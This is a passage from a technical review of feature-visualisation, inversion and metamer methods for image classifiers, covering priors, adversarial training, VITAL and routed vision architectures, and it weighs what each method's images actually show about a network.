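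An ablation on FlexiViT suggests that MACO's fixed magnitudes contribute less to its results than the method's name implies. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops, the noise and the mask that hides the parts of the image the optimisation changed least, MACO's FID rose from 211 to 325, which was worse than the 313 of the Fourier method without its own transformations. MACO remained slightly better on the distance measure, with 707 against 736. The same removals raised MACO's class score from 5.1 to 11.7, so its most natural images activated the network much less than the images made after the removals.

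They also tested 174 people, who saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to pick the one that the network would favour. Compared with seeing no images, seeing MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it, while images from the Fourier method made no significant difference. However, all the units were output categories such as "peacock" and "broccoli", so an image only had to be recognisable as a peacock to help, and the word "peacock" might have helped just as much.

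MACO takes its statistics from the pixels of real photographs. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match distributions of activations instead.

### Searching inside an image generator

A generator network that has learned to draw photographs can serve as a much stronger prior. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used one that takes a list of 4096 numbers, called a code, and returns an image. Its training had taught it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a late layer, fc6, of the classifier CaffeNet. They held the generator $G$ and the classifier fixed and searched for the code $y$ that maximises

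$$a(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y \rVert$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$. They also clipped each number in the code to roughly the range that real photographs produce. The gradient now passes from the unit to the pixels and on through the generator to the code. An image has more than 150,000 pixel values, so most ways of changing the pixels correspond to no change in the code, and a checkerboard in the pixel gradient has almost no effect.

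The resulting images show whole, well-lit objects in natural colours, such as a single table lamp in the centre of the picture. Other generators, which work from the activations of earlier, convolutional layers, gave highly repetitive fragments. The classifier was the same each time, so neither kind of image can by itself show whether it has learned the global structure of objects or only their pieces.

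Nguyen and colleagues tested for this problem by training three new classifiers, each on the 1000 usual categories plus 1000 altered copies. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator as before, units for the altered categories produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while units for the usual categories often produced normal pictures. The generator can therefore produce kinds of image that were not in its training data if they strongly activate the classifier's units.

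The test covers three coarse properties of an image but not its smaller details. Nguyen's team argues that if the image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. That is reasonable for an image made from noise with a weak prior, but this generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it may draw grass even if grass doesn't raise the unit's activation. One could check by painting out the grass and measuring the activation again.

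The match between generator and classifier also matters. Image quality was best for CaffeNet, whose activations the generator had learned to invert, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for a 50-layer ResNet. ResNet may only be a worse fit for this generator (or harder to pass gradients through, as the team also suggests), so its poorer images don't necessarily mean that it has learned vaguer features.

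### Diffusion models as priors

Recent methods use diffusion models as the prior. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of pixels or codes. A language model fills the gaps in a prompt, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the prompt, and the classifier's gradient passes back through both models to improve the choice of words.

Their baseline shows how much Stable Diffusion contributes. For 30 ImageNet categories, they made 100 images per prompt and scored how well the images activated the target category. The optimised prompts averaged 75.4, and the category name alone averaged 64.7. For the 15 categories chosen for features of the object itself, the figures were 87.9 and 86.4, so nearly everything in those images could have come from what Stable Diffusion generates when given only the name. For the 15 chosen for incidental features such as background,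 optimisation raised the score from 43.1 to 63.0, so those prompts seem to have captured something specific to the classifier.

Carnemolla and colleagues also started some searches from misleading words, such as "lion" for the tiger category, and the method still recovered features of the right class. This rules out one way for the prior to dominate, but it doesn't show whether the jungle behind a tiger matters to the classifier. To test that more directly, they added the most prominent cue from each written explanation to the prompt, and the classifier's activation went up.

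Words are a poor fit for many internal features. Zhou and colleagues ran DEXTER on a feature of the vision model DINOv3 that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, and it reached an activation of only 1.4 where other methods reached about 15. Their own method, EnergyDPS, drops the prompt and adds the gradient of the feature's activation to every step of the diffusion process. Its target is the distribution

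$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the diffusion model's distribution over images and $\beta$ sets how strongly the feature reweights it. The result is a sample from a range of images instead of one extreme.

The choice of $\beta$ can change what a feature appears to represent. For one feature, weakly guided samples showed green courts with painted lines, often without a ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared in every picture and the surroundings began to vary, so a researcher who saw only the images with the highest activation would have missed the feature's association with courts.

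On 100 random features, at similar activations, EnergyDPS images scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO images scored 0.42. Four people rated how clearly the images for each feature shared a concept, from 1 to 4. All four rated EnergyDPS higher than MACO, but the margin ranged from 0.13 to 2.55 points.

Zhou's group then replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. They describe the drop in quality as noticeable. The QualiCLIP score fell to 0.48, while the NRQM score hardly changed (6.78 to 6.74). The face-only prior still beat MACO on both. The features hadn't changed and few of them can have been about faces, so such scores mostly measure how well the generator produces images.

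The starting image can carry a prior too. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* begins its optimisation from a picture made while steering the diffusion model towards the chosen feature. Some of what the final image shows may be left over from that picture.

### Changing the network instead

Adversarial training produces networks that need hardly any image prior. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the error after the worst possible small change $\delta$ to each image:

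$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L_{\theta}(x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

To a first approximation, the worst change of size $\varepsilon$ raises the error by $\varepsilon$ times the norm of the error's gradient with respect to the pixels. Training therefore discourages weights that make the output sensitive to the faint patterns that plain gradient ascent exploits.

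In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 classifiers with standard and adversarial training. They then optimised images to maximise single units in the layer before the output, without penalising or randomly transforming the images. For the standard network, the activation rose easily, but the image usually still resembled the starting picture or showed abstract patterns. For the robust network, the images showed recognisable features. A given unit produced the same concept whether optimisation started from different photographs or from noise, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

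Engstrom and colleagues describe this as a prior on the features a network can learn. The assumption about images is now in the weights instead of the optimiser, so the pictures are better evidence about this network than a generator's pictures would be. They are not evidence about the ordinary ResNet-50, which has different weights and usually somewhat higher accuracy. Readable features also needn't be sensible. In 2025, Carnemolla's group examined a robust ResNet-50 and found that none of its five most active features for "dog sled" included a sled.

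### Invariances that the optimiser imposes

Random transformations make the optimiser indifferent to certain changes in the image, and it is easy to mistake this for indifference in the network. Left-right flips are the simplest case. Suppose the program flips the image with probability one half before each step, and write $\tilde{x}$ for the mirror image of $x$. The objective becomes

$$A(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}a(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}a(\tilde{x})$$

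Swapping $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ leaves $A$ unchanged, so an image and its mirror image always get the same score, even when the unit responds to only one of them.

A unit with activation $\max(0, w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is the vertical-edge filter from before, responds only when the bright side is on the right. A flip reverses the sign of $w \cdot x$, so the objective is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lvert w \cdot x \rvert$, with two equal peaks of 3.67. About half of the runs that start from random noise will end with the bright side on the left, where the unit's activation is zero. A researcher who looked at the images from ten runs would probably conclude that the unit detects vertical edges of either polarity.

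A unit deeper in a network responds to a larger area of the image, so a pattern and its mirror image can both appear in one picture. If a unit responds only to dogs' heads that face left, a head facing right also raises the objective, because half of the optimisation steps flip the image horizontally, and the finished image may well contain both heads.

Two ways to test whether a unit responds equally to an image and its mirror image are to run the finished image and its mirror image through the network without any transformations, or to optimise again without flips. In the first test, one of the two images gives the edge unit an activation of 7.35 and the other gives 0. The two activations may be close in the many classifiers trained on randomly flipped photographs, but the optimised images can't establish that if the optimiser imposed the symmetry.

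The same reasoning applies to the other priors. An image optimised under random shifts of 16 pixels can't show that a unit is insensitive to exact position, and one optimised under colour shifts can't show that a unit is insensitive to hue. Fel's group saw signs of hue invariance, in the form of phantom objects, in MACO images of a vision transformer, and attributed them to the data augmentation used to train such models. MACO uses only crops and noise, so a colour transformation didn't cause this result. Recolouring some photographs and comparing the class scores would still be a more direct test.

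Properties that appear in spite of the prior are better evidence about the network. Nguyen's generator was trained on photographs in natural colours, and it produced swapped colours only when the classifier had been trained on colour-swapped images. If the images had come out in natural colours, either the classifier or the generator could have been responsible.

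## Matching all the activations an image produces

Activation maximisation sets a target for a single number, so the prior determines most of what the picture looks like. Feature inversion sets a target for every activation that a reference image produces at one layer, often many thousands of numbers. The prior therefore has less influence on the picture, though it still has a lot when the layer is deep.

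### Two pixels and their sum

Suppose a layer receives an image of two pixels and outputs only their sum. The images (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) all give 4, and no later layer can recover the difference between the pixels. To invert the output 4, a program starts from some image $(x_1, x_2)$ and reduces $(x_1 + x_2 - 4)^2$ by gradient steps. The derivative is $2(x_1 + x_2 - 4)$ for both pixels, so each step changes them by the same amount and preserves the difference between them. The program ends at (2, 2) if it starts from (0, 0), at (3, 1) from (2, 0), and at (1, 3) from (0, 2), and all three results match the target exactly.

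Adding a small penalty on the squared norm makes the answer stable. The squared norm is 8 for (2, 2) and 10 for (3, 1), so the program ends very close to (2, 2) from every start. But the layer has not supplied any more information. If the original was (3, 1), the reconstruction is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the distance between activations.

*Readout Representation* (2025) therefore defines the solution of an inversion as a set of inputs instead of a single input. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of such a set by counting the independent directions in which an input can change slightly without affecting the output. This count is $d - r$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $r$, the rank of the matrix of derivatives, is the number of independent directions that do affect the output. For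 the two pixels, this gives 2 − 1 = 1.

Xu's group derived the rule for networks that process graphs, but it is ordinary linear algebra, so it applies to images too. A classifier that turns a 227 by 227 pixel colour image into 1000 scores has 154,587 inputs, so at least 153,587 independent directions leave all the scores unchanged to a first approximation. Rectifiers add more such directions, because a unit they have set to zero usually stays at zero when the input changes slightly.

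### Inverting a classifier layer by layer

To invert a layer $\Phi$ for a reference image $x_0$, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from noise and minimise

$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2} + \lambda_\alpha R_\alpha(x) + \lambda_V R_V(x)$$

The division puts layers with large and small activations on the same scale. An image that produced no activation would have a distance of 1. $R_\alpha$ sums the sixth powers of the pixel values after subtracting the average image. Doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64, so this term barely affects moderate values but strongly discourages extreme ones. $R_V$ is squared total variation, which smooths the image. The unsquared version softens edges less, but it left isolated spikes in reconstructions from layers that follow pooling.

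Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a copy of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, at each of its 20 successive steps, using 100 photographs from outside its training set. The first few layers lost almost nothing. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers still looked like the photograph, though they became fuzzier with depth. The later layers have no spatial grid, and their reconstructions contained parts similar to those in the original, but not identical or in the same arrangement. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the last layers showed several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. Some visual elements could be recovered even from the 1000 final scores, including when the image was an abstract pattern that belonged to none of the categories.

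They measured the remaining mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different test photographs. At 100%, the reconstruction would be no closer to its target than an unrelated photograph is. The errors for three strengths of the smoothing penalty were:

| Layer | Weak penalty | 10 times stronger | 100 times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
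| Third convolutional | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Fifth convolutional | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| Second without a grid | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| Final scores | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Matching the final scores gives the lowest errors but the least faithful pictures. There are only 1000 scores, and a great many images produce nearly the same values, so the program easily finds a match. The error therefore measures how well the search went and is a poor guide to how much of the photograph the layer retains.

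The blur is also hard to interpret. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the weak penalty for the first six steps, the middle one for the next six and the strong one from the fifth convolutional layer onwards, partly because the results looked better. This hundredfold increase in smoothing must cause some of the blur in the deeper reconstructions. With a much weaker penalty, the program still matched the deep layers' activations very accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural.

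Inverting only some of a layer's activations avoids part of this problem, because one can compare two reconstructions made with the same prior. The early layers of this AlexNet have two separate groups of channels. Inverting one group produced mostly broad areas of colour and inverting the other produced mostly fine detail in light and dark, although nobody had designed the groups to differ in this way.

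### Learning to invert

One can also train a second network to turn activations back into photographs, which avoids running a search for each image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered colours and rough outlines from the higher layers of an ImageNet classifier, and even from its predicted probabilities. Mahendran and Vedaldi's deepest reconstructions would lead one to expect less, but the second network also learns what photographs look like. If a layer encoded only the sum of two pixels, and the left pixel were 2 units brighter than the right one in every photograph, a trained inverter would correctly turn a sum of 4 into (3, 1), although the layer doesn't encode the difference. Its success would show that the sum determines the image when combined with what the inverter has learned about photographs.

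Images recovered from activations are close enough to the originals for many practical purposes. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) uses a learned generator to recover images from the activations of five networks. Other vision models, which had no access to those networks or their activations, gave largely the same classifications, segmentations and text outputs for the recovered images as for the originals. An attacker who intercepts activations sent from a phone to a server could recover images in the same way.

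*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) estimates the input that produced the activations by working back through the network's computation on the original image, rather than searching for any image whose activations match. The inverse depends on how the network behaves around that image, so it uses more information than the activations alone contain.

### Metamers

In the study of colour vision, metamers are lights that look identical despite having different mixtures of wavelengths. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) recounts how such matches revealed that human colour vision relies on three types of sensor. A metamer of a neural network is an image that differs from a reference image but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. Researchers make one by feature inversion, but their aim is to find out how different an image can be and still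 match, rather than to recover the original. They therefore leave out the prior.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used metamers to compare networks with people. If a layer discards only what people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should recognise any of that layer's metamers of a dog photograph as a dog. The metamer needn't look identical to the photograph, because a network trained only to name objects may reasonably discard details that people can see.

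Feather's group started each metamer as faint noise around mid-grey and took 24,000 gradient steps to reduce the normalised distance between its activations and the reference image's. In layers that end in a rectifier, noise leaves many units at zero, where the gradient vanishes, so the group treated the derivative of that last rectifier as 1 everywhere.

They kept a metamer only if it passed two checks:

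- Its activations had to match the reference's far better than chance on three measures: Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and signal-to-noise ratio. To establish chance, they computed the same measures for a million random pairs of training images, and the metamer had to fall outside the range of those values on all three.
- The network had to put the metamer and the reference in the same category.

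The matches were generally good, with correlations close to 1. In a network without feedback, a match at one layer carries over to all later layers and to the final decision, though earlier layers can still differ.

The first experiment used five standard ImageNet classifiers, and a second used five networks trained on larger datasets. Online participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and then clicked on one of 16 icons for categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each participant saw each of the 400 source photographs only once, either as the original or as a metamer from one layer of one network, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen its original. About 20 people completed each experiment.

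People recognised metamers from early layers well, since these look almost like the originals. Recognition fell with depth in all ten networks and came close to chance (about 6%) at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Variation in match quality didn't explain the fall in human recognition. Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on restyled photographs so that they would rely less on texture.

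In the main comparison, metamers from all five adversarially trained networks were more recognisable than those from standard networks, although people still failed to recognise many from the late layers. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't have this effect. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to adversarial examples was not significantly correlated with how recognisable the metamers were. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the one with less aliasing (false patterns that appear when a network samples its grids too coarsely) had much more recognisable metamers.

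Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks mostly failed to recognise late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet50. Across all networks and layers, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Networks that discard the same information should recognise one another's metamers, so much of what a standard network discards seems to be peculiar to that network.

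People might have similar peculiarities, so that each person has metamers that others don't share. Nobody can test this directly, because making a person's metamers would require access to their neurons' responses and connections. Feather's group thinks such peculiarities are unlikely to explain the results, because fairly simple changes to training or architecture removed a good part of them in networks.

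### Two pictures that match the same layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi got recognisable pieces of a flamingo from the last layers of a classifier, and Feather's group got something close to noise, though both kinds of image match their targets well. The two-pixel layer shows how this can happen. Without a penalty, gradient descent left the difference between the pixels, which the layer ignores, as it was in the starting image. In a real network the ignored directions vary from one image to another, but gradient descent still does little to change what the layer ignores. A metamer that starts as noise can therefore keep much of that noise, especially at deeper layers, which ignore more. A smoothness penalty acts on these directions, removing the noise and selecting a smoother image from the many that fit.

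Feather and colleagues tested this by adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's two penalties to their own procedure for AlexNet. People recognised the resulting images better than the metamers made without penalties. The layer and the target were the same, so the improvement came from the penalties. But it was smaller than the improvement from adversarial training, and the images remained far less recognisable than photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi had judged their reconstructions by eye with the originals available for comparison, and an object is much easier to recognise when one knows it should be there.

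The penalties also made the activations match less closely. At the first layer, only 2 of 400 images made with the strongest smoothing passed Feather's checks. Someone who wants a readable picture may accept a looser match, but part of that picture then conflicts with the layer's activations.

An unrecognisable metamer is good evidence that a layer discards something people rely on, because one matching image is enough to show that the same activations can occur without a recognisable object. This holds even if the search samples the matching images unevenly. A recognisable inversion is weaker evidence that the layer retains the object, since the prior may have steered the search towards one of the few matching images in which a person can see it.

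The search method also affects which images are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches without gradients for images that preserve a network's response. For late layers of a standard ResNet50, other networks recognised these images far better than gradient-based metamers, even though they were further from the reference photograph. Near-noise is therefore only one kind of image that produces the same response as a photograph in a standard network, and it may be overrepresented among metamers because gradient descent starts from noise.

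### Metamers for several networks

If much of the information a network discards is specific to that network, matching several networks at once should rule out many of the stranger images. Suppose a second layer outputs $2x_1 + x_2$ for the same two pixels. The image (3, 1) is the only one that gives 4 in the first layer and 7 in the second.

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) optimised one image against three or four networks in rotation, switching networks every ten steps, for 40,000 steps in total. They chose layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth and measured how often about 25 other networks recognised the resulting images.

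Metamers matched to four standard convolutional networks together were recognisable even at 80% depth, as were those matched to three adversarially trained ones. Recognition averaged 48% at the early layers, 55% at the middle and 42% at the late ones, whereas late-layer metamers in the group's previous experiments had usually stayed below 20%. The early-layer figure is oddly low because those layers should retain the most information about the image, so the optimisation may not have matched them very well. Standard vision transformers gave images that looked unnatural and unrecognisable. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them.

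Lukas and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are closer to human vision, but they used networks, not people, to test whether the images were recognisable. Many of those networks may have had more in common with the convolutional sets than with the transformers. A recognisable image from a set of networks is also weak evidence about any one of them, since each may have supplied information that the others had lost.

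*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that predict brain activity. Each model takes activations from an image classifier and uses a fitted linear formula to predict the responses in one area of one person's visual cortex. There are 1280 models, one for each combination of 80 classifiers, eight people and two areas (V1 and hV4). Ono's group sorted the classifiers into 15 families, such as VGG, ResNet and ViT, and made 9000 metamers, each of which had to preserve the predictions of every model in one family.

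They then measured how much each metamer changed each family's predictions, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the average squared distance between the predictions for two different photographs. The average change was 0.09 within the family that had generated the metamer and 0.41 in the others. A metamer made for one family therefore matches the photograph much less closely for other families, on average, even though all the models predict responses in the same part of the brain.

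Transfer also depended on direction. In one typical case, metamers made for the VGG family preserved other families' predictions fairly well, but other families' metamers did not preserve VGG's. MobileNet showed the reverse. One explanation is that VGG's predictions depend on more of the image. Another is that the families contain between 1 and 15 classifiers, and a metamer made for more classifiers is more tightly constrained. Ono and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they used no image prior and didn't check any metamer against measured brain responses or human judgements.

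In their own experiment, Kamao and colleagues searched for human metamers without first requiring an exact match in a network. They altered a photograph along directions taken from the texture statistics of an adversarially trained ResNet50, showed people both versions, and asked which of the two a third image matched. A program adjusted the size of the alteration according to the answers, to find the smallest one people could detect. People were less sensitive to alterations based on the network's early layer than to those based on later ones. The group takes this as a sign that the network's early processing is less like human vision than its late processing. This is compatible with the fall in recognition that Feather's group found at late layers, because an alteration can be hard to see without affecting recognition.

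### VITAL

Inversion normally matches each activation at its own position in the grid. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, matches only the distribution of activations in each channel, and takes its target from a set of real photographs. To visualise an output category, it uses 50 random photographs of that category. To visualise a unit inside the network, it uses the 50 small patches of training photographs that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph.

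Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations on two reference images are (8, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 4, 0, 0). VITAL sorts each list, giving (0, 0, 2, 8) and (0, 0, 0, 4), and averages them to get (0, 0, 1, 6). If the image under construction has activations (2, 0, 5, 1), its largest activation gets the largest target, its second largest the next, and so on, so the targets are (1, 0, 6, 0). The loss is the mean squared difference between activations and targets, here 0.75. The program adds up this loss over the channels of several layers and uses the gradient to adjust the pixels, with small penalties to control smoothness and contrast.

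VITAL discourages tiling, because an image full of repeated eyes would have high activations at many positions in an eye channel, whereas photographs have them at only a few. But the targets follow the current order of the activations, so VITAL doesn't fix where anything goes. It has difficulty with objects that need a complicated spatial arrangement, such as ambulances, and loses local detail in others, such as a Persian cat.

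Reference photographs also activate channels that have nothing to do with the target. If most photographs of birds contain grass, matching all the activations would put grass into the image for a unit that detects beaks. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the target unit's activation among the units of the previous layer according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer. Activations that come from grass and don't contribute to the beak unit get scores near zero.

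Görgün and colleagues made three images for each ImageNet category and compared them with images from MACO, which optimises only the phases of an image's waves, and from DeepInversion. DeepInversion maximises a category's score while keeping the average and spread of each channel's activations close to their values in training, and it doesn't work on vision transformers. They measured how often the network classified the images as the intended category, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, chose the right category name:

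| Network | Images | Network's own accuracy | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| | DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| | Photographs | – | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| | VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| | Photographs | – | 64.8% |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images for the transformer slightly more often than it recognised real photographs that the transformer had classified correctly. An image that combines the statistics of 50 photographs may be more typical of its category than most of the photographs are.

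MACO's scores are surprisingly low for a method that maximises the category's activation. They are also hard to reconcile with its original evaluation, where other classifiers recognised at least 82% of the images it made for a different ResNet. The settings probably matter, since ResNet50's accuracy on its MACO images fell from 29% to 2% when Görgün's group made them at 1024 pixels instead of 224. VITAL's advantage over MACO may therefore be smaller when each method uses its best settings, although VITAL also has a large lead over DeepInversion in CLIP accuracy.

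Fifty-eight people took part in the main user study, which had three parts:

1. Participants saw the name of a category and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image represented it.
2. They saw photograph patches that strongly activate a unit inside ResNet50 and rated how well the VITAL and MACO images reflected them.
3. They saw an image without a label and described it in their own words. A language model then measured how close the description was to the category's name.

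VITAL did best in all three parts. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods, and the worst 5% of its images began at about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others. The third part is the most convincing because the participants had nothing to guide them. The second part favours VITAL because participants rated how well an image resembled patches that strongly activate the unit, and VITAL builds its images from the statistics of such patches. Participants could have given a high rating to an image that copied irrelevant details from the patches.

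In a second study, 42 people did the task from the original MACO evaluation, which uses partly covered photographs. For nine units inside ResNet50, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. For four output categories, they were right 100% of the time with both VITAL and DeepInversion, and 93% with MACO. The differences are in the same direction but come from very few units.

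### What the reference photographs contribute

Görgün and colleagues object to image generators because nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the generator. VITAL is open to much the same objection, because its target comes from photographs of the thing it is supposed to reveal. If 50 photographs of tigers produce a picture of a tiger, the network's activations must retain enough information to draw one, but the network may not use everything in the picture to recognise tigers.

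In the group's tests on ResNet50, CLIP's accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 61.6% when the reference photographs came from outside the training set. VITAL therefore doesn't depend on photographs the network has already seen. But the new references still showed the right category, so this result doesn't answer the objection. When the references were random photographs of any subject, the images lost their coherence.

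Görgün's group also contaminated the references with photographs from other categories. With 5, 10 and 20 such photographs added, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting images was 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while the network's own accuracy stayed above 99.8%. The group stresses that even the lowest CLIP figure is better than those of earlier methods. But the images got worse while the network still classified almost all of them correctly, so the quality of a VITAL image depends heavily on its references and is weak evidence of how well the network has learned the category.

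When a unit responds to more than one thing, the reference photographs can also determine which one appears in the image. One channel of ResNet50 responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and VITAL draws either, depending on which group of patches it receives. This helps separate the two, and it is legitimate because both groups activate the channel. However, VITAL can't reveal that a unit responds to something absent from the reference photographs, whereas activation maximisation in principle can.

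Relevance weighting is the best answer to the objection, since it removes what the references contain but the target doesn't use, but the class images in the table above were made without it. When Görgün and colleagues tried it on the category "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and only the cap and its colouring remained. They describe this as a trade-off between making an image easy for people to understand and keeping it faithful to the network. One could test the weighting more strictly by adding a mark that the target unit is known to ignore, such as a small symbol in one corner, to all the references and checking whether it appears in the finished image.

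## Matching the route an image takes through a network

Feature inversion needs all of a layer's activations as its target. A routed network also produces a list of the modules its routers chose for each image. This list is a much shorter record of the image, and Cowsik and colleagues used it as a target in 2025. A few years earlier, researchers had visualised single routing decisions in networks with only two paths.

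### Maximising one gate

A multi-path network runs two or more stacks of layers side by side and mixes their outputs at several depths. Tissera, Vithanage and colleagues (2020), in *Feature-Dependent Cross-Connections in Multi-Path Neural Networks*, made the mixing depend on the image. At each mixing point, the network averages every channel of path $i$ over all positions. A small two-layer network turns these averages into one score $a_{ij}$ for each path $j$ ahead, and a softmax turns the scores into gates $g_{ij}$. The next part of path $j$ then receives

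$$Y_j = \sum_i g_{ij} X_i$$

where $X_i$ is the output of path $i$. A gate resembles a router's probability, but the network doesn't skip anything. With gates of 0.7 and 0.3, both paths ahead get the same activations at different strengths. Each gate also has a single value for the whole image, not one per patch.

Tissera's group trained a two-path version of VGG13, a convolutional classifier, on about 130,000 photographs from the first 100 ImageNet categories. They then held the network fixed and optimised an image to maximise the score of one gate, with a squared-norm penalty as the only image prior. A gate at the second mixing point produced a blue image with hardly any pattern, and a gate at the sixth produced a complicated pattern that they call "possibly related to birds". The photographs that most activated each gate were clearer. The ten for the early gate were mostly blue overall,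 and all ten for the late gate showed birds in characteristic poses.

Tissera, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2021) added two more deep gates in *End-to-end Data-Dependent Routing in Multi-Path Neural Networks*, one that responded most strongly to the body patterns of snakes and one that responded most strongly to animals with a raised upper body. They also plotted the values of the blue gate and the bird gate for all validation photographs in four categories. White sharks, which usually appear in blue water, mostly had high values on the blue gate, while sea snakes, scorpions and hummingbirds were spread over the whole range. On the bird gate, hummingbirds had high values and the other three categories had lower ones. These plots are better evidence than the synthetic images alone, because nobody had selected the photographs for their gate values.

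The blue image is probably plain because of the architecture. The gate's score depends only on channel averages, so the position of the blue makes almost no difference, and filling the whole picture with blue is an easy way to raise the average.

The group optimised the score $a_{21}$ before the softmax, as Simonyan and colleagues had done for output categories, but ranked the photographs by the gate $g_{21}$ after it. With two paths, the gate depends only on the difference between the two scores, so $a_{21} - a_{22}$ would have been a better target. For example, raising the scores from 3 and 1 to 10 and 10 would more than triple $a_{21}$ but lower the gate from 0.88 to 0.5, which divides the signal evenly. This mismatch may not have mattered much here, since the synthetic images agreed with the top photographs for all four gates.

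Showing a single image per gate can also make the gate look simpler than it is. Lasy and colleagues found that no single concept captured when a language model's router picks a given expert, so they had to combine several sparse-autoencoder features to explain the choice.

Even a correct picture of a gate's preference doesn't show what the path behind it computes. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, tested this on convolutional mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each image to two of 4, 8 or 16 experts. They bypassed the router, forced every image through every expert and measured the size of each expert's output. They then used 66 properties that people use when judging objects, such as "animal-related" or "metallic", to predict both the router's scores and the output sizes. In the four-expert model, these properties explained 42 to 54% of the variance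 in the router's scores but only 13 to 20% of the variance in output size. For one expert, the strongest predictors of the router's score were being related to animals, earth or powder, and food. The strongest predictors of its output size were fine-grained pattern and repetitive or spiky shapes, followed by animals. An image that maximises this expert's gate would probably look like an animal, and would show little about the expert's sensitivity to texture.

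### The distributed neural architecture

The distributed neural architecture, or DNA, of Cowsik and colleagues has many more choices to match. An image enters as 196 patches, and a first module processes all of them. The network then repeats the following cycle:

1. For each patch, the router for the current step computes a softmax probability $\rho_i$ for every module $i$, as in a mixture-of-experts layer.
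2. Each patch goes to the module with the highest probability in the top-1 version, or to the best two in the top-2 version.
3. Each module processes the patches it has received. If it contains an attention layer, a patch can exchange information only with other patches in the same module at that step.
4. The network collects the new vectors and passes them to the next step's router.

There is one router per step, shared by all patches, and all routers choose from the same collection of modules. A patch can therefore return to a module it has already visited. In the main models every module is a complete transformer block, with attention followed by an MLP. The top-1 version updates a patch's vector $h$ by

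$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \rho_i\,\big(M_i(h) - h\big)$$

where $M_i(h)$ is the output of the chosen module. The top-2 version adds two such terms. If $\rho_i$ is 0.69, the new vector is 69% module output and 31% old vector. This scaling lets the router learn even when $k$ is 1. *MASKerade* (2026) does the same, but with two or more experts it rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, which the DNA doesn't do.

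Cowsik's group trained both versions on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data and compared them with an ordinary vision transformer of similar size:

| | Ordinary transformer | Top-1 DNA | Top-2 DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 12, in fixed order | 18 | 24 |
| Length of a patch's vector | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Parameters in total | 22 million | 34 million | 18 million |
| Parameters used per patch | 22 million | 22 million | 18 million |
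| Accuracy on ImageNet | 79.8% | 79.1% | 78.8% |

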